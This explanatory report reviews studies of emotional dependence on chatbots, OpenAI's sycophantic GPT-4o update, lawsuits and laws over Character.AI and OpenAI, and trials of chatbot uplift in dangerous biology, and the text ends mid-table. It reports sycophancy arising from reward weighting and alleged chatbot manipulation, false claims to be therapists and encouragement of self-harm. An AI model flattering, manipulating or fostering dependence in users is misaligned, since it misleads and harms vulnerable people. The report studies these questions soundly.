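In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to those who finished. Of those recruited, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with a professional and emotionally distant personality, or a voice with a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others received practical ones, such as learning to budget. The rest could talk about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

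Questionnaires measured loneliness, how much people socialised, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use. The table separates randomised comparisons from non-randomised ones.

| Comparison | Result | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text, for the same time spent | Less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with voice | Yes |
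| Personal against open-ended conversations, for the same time spent | More loneliness, but less emotional dependence and problematic use | Yes |
| Longer against shorter use | More loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less socialising | No |
| End of the month against the beginning | Less loneliness, but also less socialising | No |

OpenAI had suspected that realistic speech would lead people to use chatbots more emotionally, so the results for voice were better than it might have feared. But voice's advantage over text shrank as people used it more. People who spent a long time with the distant voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who used text.

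The randomised comparisons also have a weakness, because the analysis adjusts for how long participants talked, which they chose after the researchers had assigned them to a group. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, this adjustment hides part of the voice's effect.

The trial had no control group that went without a chatbot, so the fall in loneliness over the month could have come from ChatGPT, from taking part in a study, or from lonely people recovering on their own. More than 60% of recruits also did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

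### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations

The trial's participants used ChatGPT because researchers had asked them to. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also studied people who used it by choice. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any human reading them, to look for emotional cues such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

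The researchers followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half their conversations. Most people's emotional use stayed level or declined over time, but it increased for a few. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

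OpenAI also surveyed heavy users and a random sample of other voice users, and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent all users.

The trial showed a similar concentration. When the researchers divided participants into ten groups by total time spent using ChatGPT, the heaviest users showed significant increases in emotional dependence and decreases in socialising. An average across all users would largely miss a problem that affects a few people badly. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, the condition most like an ordinary companion product.

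### Why heavy users are lonelier

The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Time spent with a chatbot may replace time with people. People who are already lonely may turn to chatbots. Or something else, such as a divorce or an illness, may cause both. These explanations can also combine, as when a lonely person turns to a chatbot and then sees even less of their friends.

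There is good evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations.

The trial's researchers measured loneliness at the beginning and took it into account. This helps, but it doesn't cover loneliness that starts later, such as when someone's relationship ends in the second week and they then spend every evening with the chatbot. To test the effect of heavy use properly, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, but while they can ask people to chat for five minutes a day, they can't make them want to chat for three hours.

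Following people for longer helps establish which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with other people.

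The order of events makes this stronger evidence than a single survey, but someone whose friendships were already fading might show the same pattern. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey, although the researchers corrected statistically for those who didn't. About a quarter of those who answered (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far that chatbot use itself increases loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned to give it up for longer or shorter periods. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but there was no sign that people who used AI for more hours a day did. If that result holds up, the years people spend getting used to asking a chatbot may matter more than the hours they use one each day.

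### Wanting it more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* to repeat it. The two usually increase or decrease together, but one warning sign of dependence is when someone keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendly chatbots produce this pattern.

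The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session the difference was four points. But the warm versions left people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by a similar amount. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to the level of warmth that produced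 the most attachment.

Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure includes people who used the cold versions, so it does not measure the effect of warmth. In the randomised comparison, one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one extra person for every 11. Effects of this size would still involve many people if a product had millions of users, although the pattern is an early sign of dependence and not a diagnosis.

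After a month, people who had used the warm versions had no better or worse emotional or social health than those who had used the cold ones. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial at the University of British Columbia, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. The chatbot worked no better than the diary. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

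### How training on approval produces flattery

Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest a problem with how companies train chatbots. Developers usually learn what people prefer from single conversations, when a warm chatbot is most appealing, so they may overestimate how much people will like it after a month.

The same kind of training can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. According to Willison's (2025) summary of OpenAI's account of its methods, the company first trains a model on a broad set of ideal responses. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, and how those signals are weighted can change which answers score highest.

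Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the main signal gives a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody has told it to flatter people.

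On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

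OpenAI's update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI explaining that the changes had weakened its main signal and admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had told its testers to examine tone and style but not specifically to look for sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial comparison had responded well.

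The episode shows that a company can make a chatbot more flattering by accident, and that its usual measures of success may encourage the mistake. It doesn't show that flattery made anyone dependent, because the update was public for only a few days and nobody measured its effect on users' habits. OpenAI later said that GPT-5, its default model from August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance by users.

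### What the figure of 1.2 million people means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence on it. The Decoder applied this percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

OpenAI gave the same percentage for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, for signs of psychosis or mania. It described the figures as rough estimates and said the categories overlapped, so adding them would count some people more than once.

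Even a rare problem affects many people when a product is this popular, which is a good reason for OpenAI to pay for better safeguards. But these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the problems. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are lonely, suicidal or psychotic for other reasons, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. People who depend emotionally on ChatGPT might, without it, have depended on something else or had no support at all.

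Rare signs are hard to count accurately, for the same reason that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector would have flagged so many human posts. If an automated system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false alarms. Some dependent users never say anything that reveals their dependence, so the system would miss them. The estimate covers a single week, and different people may show these signs in other weeks.

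OpenAI could learn more about what causes dependence by randomly giving users different versions of ChatGPT and comparing how often they show signs of it. It already runs such comparisons to see which version people prefer. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That requirement would slow the research but not prevent it.

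OpenAI published the estimates when it announced an update designed to handle these conversations better. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. That reduction measures the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less dependent on it.

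### Is "addiction" the right word?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, think people can become addicted to chatbots. They analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described compulsive chatbot use, and found symptoms that matched those in research on other addictions. They identified three types: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot as a companion, and endlessly pursuing questions. People found different things helpful for stopping depending on the type, so the distinction may be useful in treatment. But people who post about addiction are not a random sample, so their stories can't show how common it is.

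The standard American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but not addiction to social media or chatbots. Its definition of gambling disorder includes continuing to gamble despite harm, and most chatbot studies don't measure such harm. Measuring how often people use a chatbot is a poor substitute. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI used it several times a day, while the others used it several times a week. Their reasons included making life easier and improving their abilities, which are also good reasons to use a tool often.

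Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, provide some evidence against calling companion chatbots addictive. They assigned 183 people to spend time each day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming. However, three weeks may be too short for a strong attachment to develop.

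Kirk and colleagues also hesitate to compare chatbots with drugs, because a larger dose of a drug usually creates more dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot created less than the moderately warm one. They think that for most people, chatbots are more likely to crowd out healthier activities than to cause severe dependence, though they accept that vulnerable users may suffer serious harm. "Dependence" seems a better word than "addiction" until someone measures how many people try to cut down and fail. A version of the experiment with limits and payments could measure this within a few months.

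Many users say that chatbots make them feel less lonely, and they may well be right. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the chatbots did not improve people's emotional health. A chatbot can therefore comfort someone on a bad evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month. The students in British Columbia did better by texting a person, but they were at a university with many other new students to text. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may not have that alternative.

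## The lawsuits and laws over companion chatbots and ChatGPT

Researchers still can't say how often chatbots make people dependent. Families and state officials have sued anyway, mostly on behalf of children. Many of their claims remain unproven, and the best-known case settled before trial. California and New York have passed laws on *companion chatbots*, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters for ongoing conversation.

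### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The chatbots on Character.AI include imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, which runs the service, after leaving Google in 2021. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

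Garcia alleges that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. According to Garcia, characters had romantic and sexual conversations with him, and one claimed to be a licensed therapist. His real therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

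This account comes from the *Order* (2025) in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether the case could continue. At that stage the judge, Anne Conway, had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they amounted to a valid claim. She therefore made no finding about why Sewell died. Separating cause from effect would have been difficult at trial, as it is in the research on loneliness.

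### What the judge decided

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred the whole case. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so they relied on the right of Character.AI's users to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller argue on behalf of young male customers.

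But Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again later. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a social media company leaves decisions about posts to an AI model.

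Judge Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Under a rule called *strict liability*, the seller of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care. Courts don't usually apply this rule to words or ideas. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia's complaints about the design included, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as saying "uhm".

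Conway's order dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and it kept Google in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google knew about the dangers from its own research and supplied computing services suited to Character.AI's particular needs. Google told Claims Journal (2025) that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app. Character.AI said it would keep fighting the case and that it had safety features to protect minors.

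### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks Conway got this wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) points out that Barrett was discussing how social media companies select and remove other people's posts, whereas Character.AI generates new text. It adds that the rights at stake belonged to the users, so it hardly matters whether a human editor made an expressive choice. In 2011 the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, and Character.AI does this too.

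The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. FIRE also feared that people could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas they dislike.

These are good reasons to treat chatbot output as speech, but doing so would not have defeated Garcia's whole case. A parent can object to a missing age check without objecting to any idea, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that misleads customers about its product.

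AEI replies that Garcia's case is ultimately about words, however her lawyers frame it. That argument is more convincing for some features than for others. Saying "uhm" and flattering users are design choices, but they are also part of what the chatbot says. A free-speech defence would therefore help companies most against the claim that the way a chatbot talks makes people dependent, which is also the claim closest to the capability critics' worry about addictive products.

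FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately. The case settled before it could set a binding precedent, so other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

### Limits on minors and a settlement

More families sued while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) counted six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI by October of that year.

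Late in 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company described its changes as "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its competitors' (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026 it announced further measures to monitor conversations more closely and direct users who mention self-harm to support.

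In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. This spared the families a trial, but no jury examined what caused Sewell's death. The public also lost a chance to see Character.AI's internal records, which could have shown what the company knew about users' dependence. Outside researchers can rarely get such records.

### The bankruptcy and the auction

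Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allowed. In such a sale, people with claims against the company usually have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the new owner. This weakens the economists' remedy of liability, because the threat of damages works best on a company that expects to survive and has money to pay.

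Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's suit and had identified potential violations of privacy and consumer protection law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the chatbots of posing as licensed professionals and encouraging children to use illegal drugs. No court has ruled on those accusations.

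The users' conversations were also for sale. The year before, Garcia (2025) had told a Senate committee that chatbots' use of memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned auction. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the sale covered the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, one $10 million offer came from a company formed the day before and put no privacy limits on the buyer.

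The auction took place on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two winners:

- **Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC** bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million.
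- **Disney** bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with some of its legal claims.

In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model, according to Garcia's complaint. As part of the deal, Google also rehired both founders and hired several other important employees, so Character.AI's decline can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

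Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says adults' information will move with the app so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories, and the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. This answers much of the attorneys general's objection about children, although the transferred accounts might still include some held by children who registered with a false age. Adults must rely largely on the buyer's stated commitment to maintain privacy standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

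### From one family to ten states

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI* made the same kind of claim about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, that others had made about Character.AI. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had become Adam's closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

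On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The 83-page complaint also describes tragedies involving people who had used ChatGPT, including a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

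In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, AEI's Clay Calvert (2026) predicted that the suit would likely become a "playbook" for other plaintiffs and show legislators which chatbot features to consider banning. Six weeks after the article, on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states used the same lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. Texas filed its own suit that month.

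Four individuals sued OpenAI on the same day as the eight states, with help from the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that had also worked on Garcia's case. A mother had filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before.

OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, the company says that safety is a priority and that it has improved ChatGPT's training to respond to signs of distress. Those improvements may help current users, but they don't show whether earlier versions were safe enough.

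### Four ways to sue a chatbot company

The lawsuits mostly rely on four legal theories.

| Theory | What the plaintiff argues | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Product defect | The company designed the chatbot in a way that made harm likely | A judge may decide that words caused the harm, and that words aren't a product |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a danger and didn't tell users or parents | The plaintiff must show that the missing warning led to the injury |
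| Deceptive safety claims | The company called the chatbot safe when it wasn't | The claim must be specific enough to mislead someone |
| Children's data | The company collected children's data without proper consent | The company may say it didn't know the users were children |

In her claim about warnings, an example of the second theory, Garcia said that she would have kept Sewell from using the app if she had known about its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't said she regularly monitored his technology or read warnings, but Conway did not require her to say so.

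The eight states rely mainly on the third theory, arguing that OpenAI falsely reassured the public, and parents in particular. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safeguards that users could easily get around, and OpenAI's broken pledge of computing power for safety research. Their examples of harm range from encouragement of suicide to bad tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users were children.

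This approach suits a state because consumer protection law usually lets it seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that the product caused any particular death. The main issue becomes the difference between what OpenAI said and what it knew. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress and dependence among its users make it harder to accuse the company of hiding the problem after that date, but the states could use the same figures to argue that it knew about the danger and kept reassuring parents.

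### Flattery as evidence of intent

The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate people, keep them talking and make them dependent. This allegation combines three claims: that ChatGPT behaved in these ways, that the behaviour made people dependent, and that OpenAI wanted that result.

The first claim has good evidence behind it, since OpenAI admitted that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too flattering. The experiments on friendly chatbots give some support to the second, though the effects were modest and the participants were adults. The third is the hardest to prove, because OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which looks more like a response to a mistake than part of a plan.

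The states' case would be much stronger if internal documents showed that employees expected a warmer personality to make lonely users dependent and that managers approved it to increase use. Documents showing only that users preferred the warmer version would be consistent with an ordinary attempt to make a better product.

### What the statutes require

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions set duties in advance, while lawsuits deal with harm after it happens and their results depend on the facts of each case.

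| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human | At the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The company must have a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | The company must have a protocol to detect such thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
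| Extra protection for users it knows are minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material | None |
| Who enforces it | Injured users, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Starting in July 2027, California also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law's definition covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may apply to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Both states enacted further child-safety laws in October 2026.

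The crisis protocols are probably the most useful part of these laws. They apply when someone may be in immediate danger, and a new owner of Character.AI would have to follow them even if it dropped the company's voluntary limits. Counting referrals will give researchers figures they don't have now, though it won't show whether anyone got help.

The reminders are less convincing as a remedy for dependence. Most adults already know that a chatbot isn't human, and someone who opens one for 20 minutes ten times a day may never see a three-hour reminder. Neither law limits flattery or emotional warmth, so they barely affect the behaviour most likely to create attachment. Leaving that behaviour alone also makes the laws easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because courts generally accept rules that make a company state plain facts about its product more readily than rules about what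 it may say.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information on how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, enforced their age limits and made money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

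In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the subpoenas were part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, and that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Such an investigation can lead to a case against a company, but a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The FTC can demand internal records that outside researchers lack, including those on how a company measures engagement. If it publishes what it learns, its inquiries may contribute more to the debate about dependence than a confidential settlement would.

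### Who loses access?

Limits on chatbots also affect people who use them without trouble. In September 2026, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the request was part of the case Florida had filed in June. If the court granted the request, teenagers who use ChatGPT for help with algebra could lose that help because of other teenagers' conversations about suicide.

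Age limits also require a company to check users' ages. Checks strict enough to keep children out may require adults to show identity documents before they can have a private conversation. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors but left them some other features, which is less drastic than a full ban, though it still removed something that many teenagers presumably enjoyed safely.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes free-market policies among state legislators, makes a related argument about competition, that without First Amendment protection only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits and compliance. This is plausible for litigation, since OpenAI can pay for a dozen cases more easily than a start-up can. It is less persuasive against the New York and California rules, because a notice and a referral to a crisis line are fairly cheap. A companion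 chatbot also isn't any safer for a child because the company that makes it is small.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy, argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption" and that existing rules on privacy and consumer protection already apply to chatbots. That is a good answer to companies that want to wait for new legislation, but it doesn't justify every remedy a state might request. A ban on ChatGPT for all minors needs stronger evidence than a requirement to describe its risks accurately.

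### The precedent of social media

State attorneys general reached a large settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have made the attorneys general more eager to sue technology companies. Many of the claims against OpenAI closely resemble the ones Meta settled, including allegations that OpenAI misled the public about safety and collected children's data without proper consent. The social media cases also included accusations similar to the one that OpenAI designed its product to build dependence.

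Some rulings in those cases help plaintiffs. Conway noted in the order that a federal judge in California had allowed product claims over how social media platforms function, rather than what people post on them. But a California state judge had found that Facebook was more like a service, and courts remain divided. The Meta settlement doesn't resolve that disagreement, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

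Chatbot companies may find it harder than Meta to defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A social network can say that a user wrote the harmful message, but OpenAI's own model wrote ChatGPT's side of every conversation.

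## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology

To study whether chatbots could help novices make biological weapons before an attack happens, researchers give volunteers tasks that resemble parts of the work and measure how much a chatbot helps. Novices answer written questions about biology far better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. But in the only large laboratory trial so far, novices with a chatbot were no more likely to finish the work than those without one. Both of the main studies used models from mid-2025, and there is little evidence about current ones.

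### The first studies

In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The chatbots gave the students relevant information, some of which could have helped a person with bad intentions. But every student had a chatbot, so nobody could say how much they would have learned from a search engine. A comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) therefore records no controlled estimate for it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

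RAND, an American think tank, added a comparison group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams planned hypothetical attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts judged how workable the 15 teams' plans were, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. The plans had serious flaws with or without a model. The models had their normal safeguards and refused some requests, so the study didn't measure what they could have contributed without those refusals.

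*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an OpenAI trial, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered questions the public version would refuse. On a ten-point scale for the accuracy of written answers, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

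The samples were so small that these results were compatible with both no effect and a worrying effect. OpenAI's comparisons were between groups of about 25 people. The problem was worse in the first laboratory trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. Five had an AI model and five had only the internet. Suppose the model truly doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. The expected difference between the groups would be one person, and one unusually careful participant in the internet-only group could hide it. The Los Alamos results leaned towards the AI group, and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, but both trials were too small to settle much.

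Anthropic's 2025 trials of planning on paper gave larger effects. According to the same comparison of studies, uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4, though without a test of statistical significance. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards.

### Why exam scores alarmed experts

Trials with people are slow, so AI companies mostly relied on *benchmarks*, exams they can give a new model in an afternoon. They reasoned that a model that knows less than a biologist probably can't replace one as an adviser, so they could take the results as reassuring as long as models scored below experts.

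The Virology Capabilities Test removed that reassurance in early 2025. It covers practical problems in laboratory work, the kind people normally ask an experienced colleague about. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a candidate has to identify every correct one, so a guesser facing five statements has a one in 32 chance of getting the question right. Expert virologists averaged about 22%, even with time to look things up. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialities.

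The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same on its private exams. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions at the start of 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, and models had begun to beat experts on questions that included photographs.

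This was alarming because many people had assumed that good practical advice was scarce and that this protected everyone. A model that gives such advice to anyone who asks might remove an important obstacle. But an exam tests a model's answers, and the danger depends on what a person can do with them. High scores meant that exams could no longer be used to show that a model was safe, but they didn't prove that it was dangerous.

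### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and about half were studying a biological subject. They worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

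Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a chatbot. They then received five tasks representing skills needed to make a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to work out which of the available supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

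The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the trial measured what help the models could give if safeguards failed. This is the right way to test their abilities, but it overstates the help an ordinary customer could get.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work, and Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that completing all three would be their main measure of success.

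| Measure | Internet alone | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
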